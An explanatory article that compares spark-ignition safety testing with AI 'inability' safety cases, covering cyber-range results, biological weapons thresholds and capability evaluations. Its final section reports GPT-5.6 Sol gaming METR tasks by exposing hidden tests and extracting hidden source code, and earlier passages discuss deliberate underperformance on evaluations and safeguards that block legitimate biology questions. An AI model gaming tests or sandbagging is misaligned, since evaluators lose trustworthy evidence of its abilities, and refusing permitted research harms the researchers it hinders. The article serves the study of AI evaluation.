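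IEC warns that a circuit assessed in this way may still ignite the gas in the apparatus, because the apparatus varies in sensitivity. Cawley's results suggest that the curves themselves are another reason. For capacitors above 100 microfarads, the published US curve agreed well with the voltages at which he measured about 400 ignitions per million sparks, a rate that would ignite the gas in about half of all 400-turn tests. A circuit exactly on such a curve therefore has about an even chance of igniting the gas in a test, and only the safety factor lowers that chance. The curve was more cautious for small capacitors. Its limit for one microfarad was about 80 volts, while Cawley needed about 130 volts to reach the same ignition rate.

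### Differences between laboratories

A single result depends partly on the state of the machine. *A Statistical Determination of Spark Ignition Safety Factors* (Cawley, 1986) used 100 trials of 400 turns to establish each average igniting current or voltage. Another Bureau of Mines report, *Influence of environmental factors on spark ignition probability*, describes significant variation even when researchers closely controlled the gas and the circuit. The study varied temperature, pressure and humidity to look for a cause. The IEC expects normal changes in these conditions to have little effect and relies on calibration to detect any that matter.

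MSHA's specimen sheet suggests how large the variation can be. Its calibration circuit ignited the gas on the second turn before the test and on the seventh turn after it. At the rates Cawley measured, the chance of igniting that early was less than 1% in each case. If the sheet records a real test, that apparatus was far more sensitive than Cawley's. An insensitive apparatus can also pass calibration. One half as sensitive as Cawley's at 110 milliamps would still have about a 22% chance of igniting the gas within 400 turns.

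Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), set up a comparison between laboratories called *Program "Spark Ignition" 2010*. It installed twelve circuits and their power supply in a box that participants could not alter. Each laboratory ran every circuit until it had caused 20 ignitions, then calculated the ignition probability. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so much larger differences between laboratories would point to the apparatus or the way people used it. PTB noted that the standard's description of the apparatus leaves room for interpretation.

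The test results varied enough that IECEx, the international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, published *Recommendations for performing spark ignition tests with spark test apparatus (STA)* (2013). The document gives no figures for the spread, but it says a large spread is likely because of the apparatus's design and the way laboratories use it.

Some of the advice covers faults that calibration can miss. An apparatus left unused for about a month may lose sensitivity, so IECEx recommends running it in air for 20,000 turns, or about four hours, to oxidize the disc, even if it has just passed calibration. After an ignition, the tester should flush the chamber with 10 to 20 times its volume of fresh gas to remove moisture. IECEx also recommends watching the test circuit on an oscilloscope, because a circuit with a temperature limiter may heat up and switch itself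 off partway through the test. The tester could then record a pass for a circuit that was no longer producing sparks.

PTB has since extended its comparisons to other tests, and IECEx has made participation compulsory for its laboratories. By 2021, the scheme had 111 laboratories in 34 countries, according to Ex-Magazine's *The "PTB Ex proficiency testing scheme"* (2021). In a round on the internal resistance of batteries, the spread of results fell from 16.1 to 12.9 milliohms after the laboratories discussed their first attempts and repeated the test. Across the scheme, the organizers traced some differences in results to errors in equipment and preparation, which training can reduce, and others to ambiguous standards.

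## The cyber inability template and the models that outgrew it

Spark testers can use real gas, but nobody can let an AI model attack a real power station, so any argument that a model can't carry out cyberattacks has to rely on proxy tasks. Arthur Goemans and six colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set out such an argument step by step in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in November 2024. The template describes a hypothetical model, and developers would fill in their own results. AISI thought the template could work for some models of the time. By December 2026, two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network that AISI had designed to be hard to attack.

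### From the top claim to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. The top claim is too broad to prove directly, so the developer splits it into narrower claims, or substitutes a claim about something testable, until evidence can support each one. Every split or substitution depends on a side-claim, for example that the narrower claims together cover the original. The notation also includes defeaters, which are known reasons a claim might be false.

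The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think a number would suggest a rigour AI evaluations do not yet have. The developer then separates conventional cyberattacks, which rely on techniques attackers already use, from novel ones, which would rely on methods nobody yet knows.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The attacker uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supplies. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity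 apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

The developer can look for the harmful uses that demand the least skill rather than test every risk model. It reasons that a model incapable of these uses is unlikely to be capable of harder ones. Spark testers reason similarly when they fill the chamber with the most easily ignited mixture.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. A program can grade them, since the model either finds the flag or does not. One set tests whether the model can find vulnerabilities, which might mean identifying the file that contains a flaw and then the lines of code that cause it. Another set tests whether it can exploit them. To set the threshold, the evaluators measure or estimate how well non-experts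 and apprentices do with only internet search. The model stays below the threshold if it scores no higher than the apprentices.

The developer must then show that the score reflects what the model can do. That means the evaluators tried as hard as the attacker would to get results from the model, and the model did not deliberately underperform. The table follows this branch from top to bottom.

| Step | What the developer claims | What supports it |
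|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Conventional and novel attacks cover every case | Assumption |
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest harmful uses | Earlier research and expert review |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them could not help with a real attack | Experiments or expert estimates |
| Threshold | The apprentices' score marks the point of real usefulness | Experiments or expert estimates |
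| Quality of the proxy | Only the choice of tasks and threshold matters | Assumption |
| Test set-up | The set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert input |
| Result | The model scored no higher than the apprentices | Test scores and independent review |
| Elicitation | The evaluators tried hard enough, and the model did not hold back | Records, audits and fine-tuning |
| Causes of a low score | Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ones | Assumption |

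Only the model's score is a direct measurement. Experiments could support the threshold, but volunteers lack a criminal's motives and constraints, so the results may not apply to real attacks. Asking experts instead puts judgement back into the argument. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scores on separate tasks may not reflect what a model could do by combining skills.

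The cyber inability template treats each claim as true or false, and suggests that later work attach probabilities. If a branch has nine independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied to part of the template would give the branch a 63% chance of holding.

The template's definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap, although it assumes that the two cover every case and treats this as logically true because they are opposites. It defines a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described but nobody has yet carried out fits neither definition. A developer could close the gap by counting every attack that isn't conventional as novel, but that would move more of the risk into the part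 of the template that has no tests.

The developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is closer to a control argument than an inability argument, since it allows that the model might be capable of such attacks and relies on the developer to react. The template lists two defeaters: the harm might come faster than the response, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

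A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. A developer's emergency plan for its own model therefore gives limited protection once an open-weight model has the same abilities.

### The limits that the authors and AISI set

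AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* recommends the template for systems with low enough capabilities and warns that confidence should fall as test scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the exercises represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is underperforming on purpose. If a model scores far below the threshold, the margin can absorb errors on these points, much as a safety factor does for a circuit.

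More capable models need other arguments, such as a case that safeguards will prevent misuse. AISI expects these arguments to contain inability claims too. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against malicious users still has to argue that the model itself is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

Goemans and colleagues call completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. AI models are opaque and can act in a huge number of ways, so a developer cannot easily show that it has found every relevant risk model or used enough test set-ups. Goemans and colleagues built the template around a human attacker who uses a model for help. They called the ability of AI systems to carry out attacks on their own speculative and left it for later research.

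### From a 32-step attack to a hardened network

Within a year and a half, AISI was measuring those abilities. Capture-the-flag exercises mostly test skills one at a time, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

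Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

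Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment (operational technology). AISI cautioned that this result gave little information about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6. The Cooling Tower result matters more for a safety case. A developer who had relied on the April failure would have had to rewrite the case within weeks, and there was no new model name to prompt a review.

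The exercises that the template relies on were also becoming too easy. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks includes six that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI let it process only 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A set of tasks that the best models almost always solve cannot support a claim of inability for those models.

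Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes some commentators' argument that Mythos was overhyped because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That counts against Mythos being exceptional, but it gives no reason to think either model was weak.

OpenAI grades the cyber abilities of its own models, and in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. A developer that reaches this conclusion can no longer argue that its model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so its safety case has to rely on safeguards and on limiting who can use the model.

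AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a test on AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

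Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to build and "was solved the first time we used it".

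How the models succeeded is relevant to the template's untested category of novel attacks. They were given only the objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Stealing an administrator's password is a conventional aim, so the whole attack may not count as novel in the template's sense. But the models devised new techniques along the way, which a list of known techniques could not have included.

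The runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The non-expert in the template has $1,000 and several weeks, enough for five such runs with the newer model. They would still need access to the network, suitable software around the model and a way past its safeguards. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

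The test also differed from a real attack in ways that favoured the models. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it worked poorly on simulated machines. An error in the router's settings let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in through its outer computers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

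AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. That limits what the test shows about the public versions, but it is the right way to test inability, which has to hold without safeguards. AISI also expects that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Zero Energy makes a broad claim of inability very hard to defend, though it does not settle whether Astra could break into a well-guarded power company.

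### Criticism from safety engineers

Some safety engineers had objected to the form of the argument, regardless of what the models could do. Feakins and colleagues, who made the comparison with test-flying an aircraft, criticize the template's treatment of novel attacks. In the template, the developer claims that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and attaches evidence without explaining how it establishes the claim. The omission matters because evidence that a developer monitors for new attacks and can withdraw the model shows how the developer would respond to a risk, but not whether the risk exists.

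More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that developers rely on tests of the finished model instead of evidence from the whole life of a system. Under their approach, a developer addressing weapons knowledge would start with the training data, which is too large to clean completely, and explain what further training and guardrails it added. It would then record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. Without that process, they fear "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing industries that use them, such as nuclear power and aviation, and argue that this justification fails if researchers borrow the name without the methods.

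A related objection is that safety depends on where and how people use a system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model which could help a non-expert make a biological weapon causes harm only if somebody has the intent and resources to use its help. The paper proposes a safety case that covers the ethics of using a system, the organization and equipment around it, and the model itself. In the part about general-purpose models, the developer argues for each dangerous ability either that the model lacks it (an inability argument) or that controls reduce the risk.

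Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, so they represent one school of safety engineering rather than two independent assessments. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. This weakens the support that the record of older industries gives to AI safety cases.

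The objection about context has less force against inability arguments than against other arguments. A certificate for an intrinsically safe instrument specifies a gas group and a range of conditions, not the plant where the instrument will operate, and the assessor assumes the worst case within those limits. An inability argument can cover many uses in the same way if the evaluators assume a hostile user and no safeguards. This matters for a general-purpose model because its developer cannot know every use in advance. Habli and colleagues partly accept this, calling assurance about capabilities "essential" because some abilities are a concern in any context.

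AISI offers the more practical defence that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is already making an inability argument, and that writing it out makes disagreements easier to find. For example, Feakins and colleagues could criticise the template by pointing to a single numbered claim and saying what was missing. They also credit the evaluation methods in this literature with "significant rigour".

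None of this answers the complaint about development. The template requires almost no evidence about how the developer trained the model, so a developer could complete it without knowing why the model lacks an ability. That developer would have little basis for predicting whether the next version will lack it too.

### What a failed proxy task can show

Failure on a proxy task is weak evidence if the model gets only a few attempts. Suppose a model fails a range ten times in a row. The calculation used earlier for clean safety records, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who used the model for ten independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs on a difficult range can be expensive, but an attacker may be able to afford as many.

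The template focuses on the easiest harmful uses, but evaluators judge what is easy by human standards. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. A model might therefore fail a beginner's exercise and still succeed at part of an attack that usually takes an expert. Laboratories can find the most easily ignited gas mixture by varying its concentration, but evaluators cannot find the easiest cyberattack for a model by varying a single quantity.

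An energy limit also protects against causes of sparks that nobody has listed. Whether a wire breaks, a contact wears out or a miner uses a file, the spark still needs enough energy to ignite the gas. As long as the test is at least as harsh as real use, the assessor need not foresee each accident. The template has no comparable quantity, so its conclusion depends on the list of risk models. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer could unknowingly leave them off the list. They suggest that national cybersecurity authorities could help.

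Zero Energy suggests that expert help would reduce this problem without removing it. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design, but a router error in the finished range still gave the models an unintended route. If specialists can miss a way into a small network they designed themselves, a developer probably can't list every way to attack networks it has never seen.

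A failed test is better evidence that a model cannot cause a harm when it measures a skill that almost every attack needs. A model that loses track of a task after a few steps could not take over a large network by any method, including methods that nobody has described. The best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI, so gaps in a list of attack strategies mattered less for them. Mythos Preview and the Astra models have the basic skills, so a model like these that fails one exercise may still succeed by a route the evaluators did not test.

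## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds: when a developer cannot rule a capability out

Evaluators can watch an AI model attempt a whole cyberattack on a simulated network, but they have no equivalent test for biological weapons, because much of the work takes place in a laboratory and the product would be dangerous. Developers therefore have only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make one. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it had this ability, although neither had shown that it did.

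### From a claim of inability to precaution

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Until May 2025, the company released all its models under a baseline called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must move up to ASL-3 if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one.

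Under the second condition, a model stays at the baseline only if an inability argument succeeds. Such an argument succeeded for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic found did not need ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model in May 2025, but it applied the ASL-3 protections anyway. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that the model was close enough to the threshold "that we can't rule it out". He described a risk that Claude might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could.

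Researchers call this kind of added help uplift. *System card*, a summary of the weapons section of the Opus 4 card, lists uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. In one of the trials, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can show that a model helps people write a better plan, but not that they could carry it out. With groups this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

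OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but chose to treat the launch as High. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The rating had some basis in testing, since Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain measures.

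OpenAI repeated the wording about definitive evidence in its *GPT-5* system card. By November 2026, its language was firmer. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold, though he notes that scores on the relevant biological tests had slipped slightly.

By applying these safeguards, both companies moved from an inability argument to a control argument, which has to hold again for every new version. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a lapse that the biosecurity research organization found in an early version of the model. With its external filters switched off, that version rarely refused requests about evading screening, unlike earlier models in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With full safeguards, the model had refused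 them throughout.

### How a test score becomes a High rating

GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released to approved organizations in October 2026, shows how much judgement goes into such a rating. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions about topics that could be used either for science or to cause harm.

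On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. The two models have identical weights, so the 15-point gap cannot be due to a difference in underlying knowledge.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training is hiding an ability. This adjustment raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for High capability, and the model passed the High thresholds on three of four tests. The adjustment resembles a safety factor because it assumes the model could have answered the questions it refused. But laboratories set the limits for sparks through experiments that ignite gas, whereas nobody has shown that a model scoring 80% on this test would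 make a novice dangerous.

### Two findings for Claude Opus 5.5

By 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The table compares them with OpenAI's High threshold and with CBRN-4, an earlier Anthropic threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording of CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, and the wording of CBRN-4 comes from a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025).

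| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | A novice | Severe biological harm |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making and using known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 (in part) | A second-tier state weapons programme | Matching a first-tier programme |
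| Anthropic CB-2 (2026 wording) | A team without world-leading specialists | Developing a novel weapon from start to finish |

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 as a model with CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) shows that the CB-1 finding was still precautionary, because Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passed CB-1, although the evidence had grown since Opus 4. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time.

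The CB-2 finding is still an inability argument. Expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. Its finding for Mythos 5.1 rested on similar weaknesses, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much that evidence depended on evaluations by people. Such evaluations can uncover weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss, but another group of experts might elicit more capability from the model.

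The definition of CB-2 had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires that a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Shortly after the change, in June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. Its *Claude Fable 5* system card calls this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That help might have crossed the threshold under the older wording.

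Anthropic extended the CB-2 finding to two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning that they could not have reached CB-2 either because they were less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, which was released in October 2026. Certifiers make a similar inference when they allow a device certified for hydrogen to be used in propane, but the ranking of gases rests on one measured property, while a model's rank can vary between tasks. On part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 outperformed the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

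### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can at least test whether AI helps novices with some of the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. For the largest such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

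The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. They were then given goals but no instructions, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

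The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

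Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

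Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell during the study.

### Why the null result does not establish inability

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to 17%).

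The trial also had no positive control like the calibration circuit in a spark test. A third group tutored by an experienced biologist could have served as one. If the tutored novices had also mostly failed within eight weeks, the trial would have provided little evidence about AI. If they had mostly succeeded, the AI group's failure would have been much stronger evidence that the models gave little useful help.

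Elicitation was weak as well. Participants chose their own prompts, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. This is realistic behaviour for novices, but an inability argument has to cover a user who gets the most out of the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

A later analysis suggests that wrong advice from the models caused many of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, only 29 people could have succeeded, because only they used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 (41%) did succeed. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because the trial recorded 56 people as requesting the correct fragments, but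 many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle poor prompts better. The null result is therefore weakest as evidence about the models that developers are now assessing.

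The work in the trial may also have been easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials in secret, and did some tasks that Hong and colleagues had simplified. So a larger effect in a repeat of the trial would not by itself show that a novice could make a weapon.

### What plays the part of ignition energy

An energy limit works because methane needs the same energy to ignite no matter who made the circuit. A weapons threshold has no such constant, because whether somebody can make a weapon depends on their skill, materials, equipment and other information as well as on the model. The closest counterpart to ignition energy is what the person still lacks to succeed, which may be little for a virologist and a great deal for a novice. A model is dangerous to the extent that it can provide what they lack, but no model may be able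 to provide all of it, since advice cannot replace materials.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says the risk along the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. The novice trial is one such snapshot.

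Evaluators also cannot choose a single worst-case user equivalent to the most easily ignited mixture in the spark test. Novices need the most help, but Hong and colleagues suggest that they are also worse at asking good questions and spotting wrong answers, so an expert might gain more from the same model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, and Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes the users as scientists. A trial with novices would not have measured how much the model could help such users.

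How far an attacker using a model falls short of success can change while the model stays the same. The shortfall shrinks as users become better at prompting, and it may also shrink if new tools automate laboratory work. It grows if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers more strictly. A developer's finding can therefore go out of date without any change to the model, whereas a finding about a circuit holds unless the circuit's parts deteriorate or somebody alters it.

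Added help also has to be measured against a baseline. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are aimed at help beyond what is possible without AI language models. If the baseline included rival models, a developer could argue that its own model added almost nothing because others already gave the same help, and every other developer could argue the same. Certifiers avoid this problem because they reject an instrument that can ignite gas even if the plant has many other ignition sources.

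### For and against acting on uncertainty

The argument for precaution is that a developer should have to show that its model is safe, because a mistake could kill many people. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Explosion protection follows the same principle. A circuit may not go into a hazardous area until it has passed an assessment, and nobody has to prove that it would cause an explosion to keep it out. Anthropic adds that activating ASL-3 early had a practical benefit, because it could test and improve the protections before it needed them.

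Those protections include classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic says the classifiers require a moderate amount of extra computation and may occasionally block legitimate questions. Later safeguards appear to block far more. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark includes questions about harmless or borderline biology that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37% of these questions in October 2026 and 57% in early November. Researchers who get no answer are hindered in their work, while the benefit of the safeguards depends on an ability that nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory trial with novices.

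The evidence can be thin for individual models too. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic thought, but was not certain, that the model would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons. It still gave Sonnet 5 the same protections as the more capable Opus 5.

Precaution is also hard to reverse. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax the protections on Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but that conclusion would have required the inability argument it had been unable to make. Models released since then can receive the same rating because they are about as capable as an earlier one. The burden of proof is much easier to meet in explosion protection. MSHA's 1,000-turn spark test takes 12.5 minutes, whereas the novice trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later, when newer models were already in use.

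These objections are strongest against broad restrictions. A filter for a narrow set of weapons questions barely affects most users, so even a small chance that the model is dangerous could justify it. Limits on ordinary biology research need better evidence. Anthropic partly follows this logic. It restricts access to some dual-use biology research on Opus 5.5, which it judges to be below CB-2, but not on the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In effect, it applies a margin below the threshold, as circuit assessors do, but it has no measured quantity for deciding how large that margin should be.

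Precautionary safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND found that several open-weight models were comparable in ability to the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If the developer of such a model cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it cannot rely on refusals or filters. It would have to make the model unable to help, or not release the weights.

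## Measuring the upper limit of a model's ability: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

An inability argument depends on the most a model can do, but a test records only what the model did with a particular set of tools and instructions. Evaluators faced this problem in 2026. Their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, and they gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day.

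### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability as a time horizon. It finds out how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure refers to human working time, not how long the model runs.

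METR (2026) tested Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating attempts.

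| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

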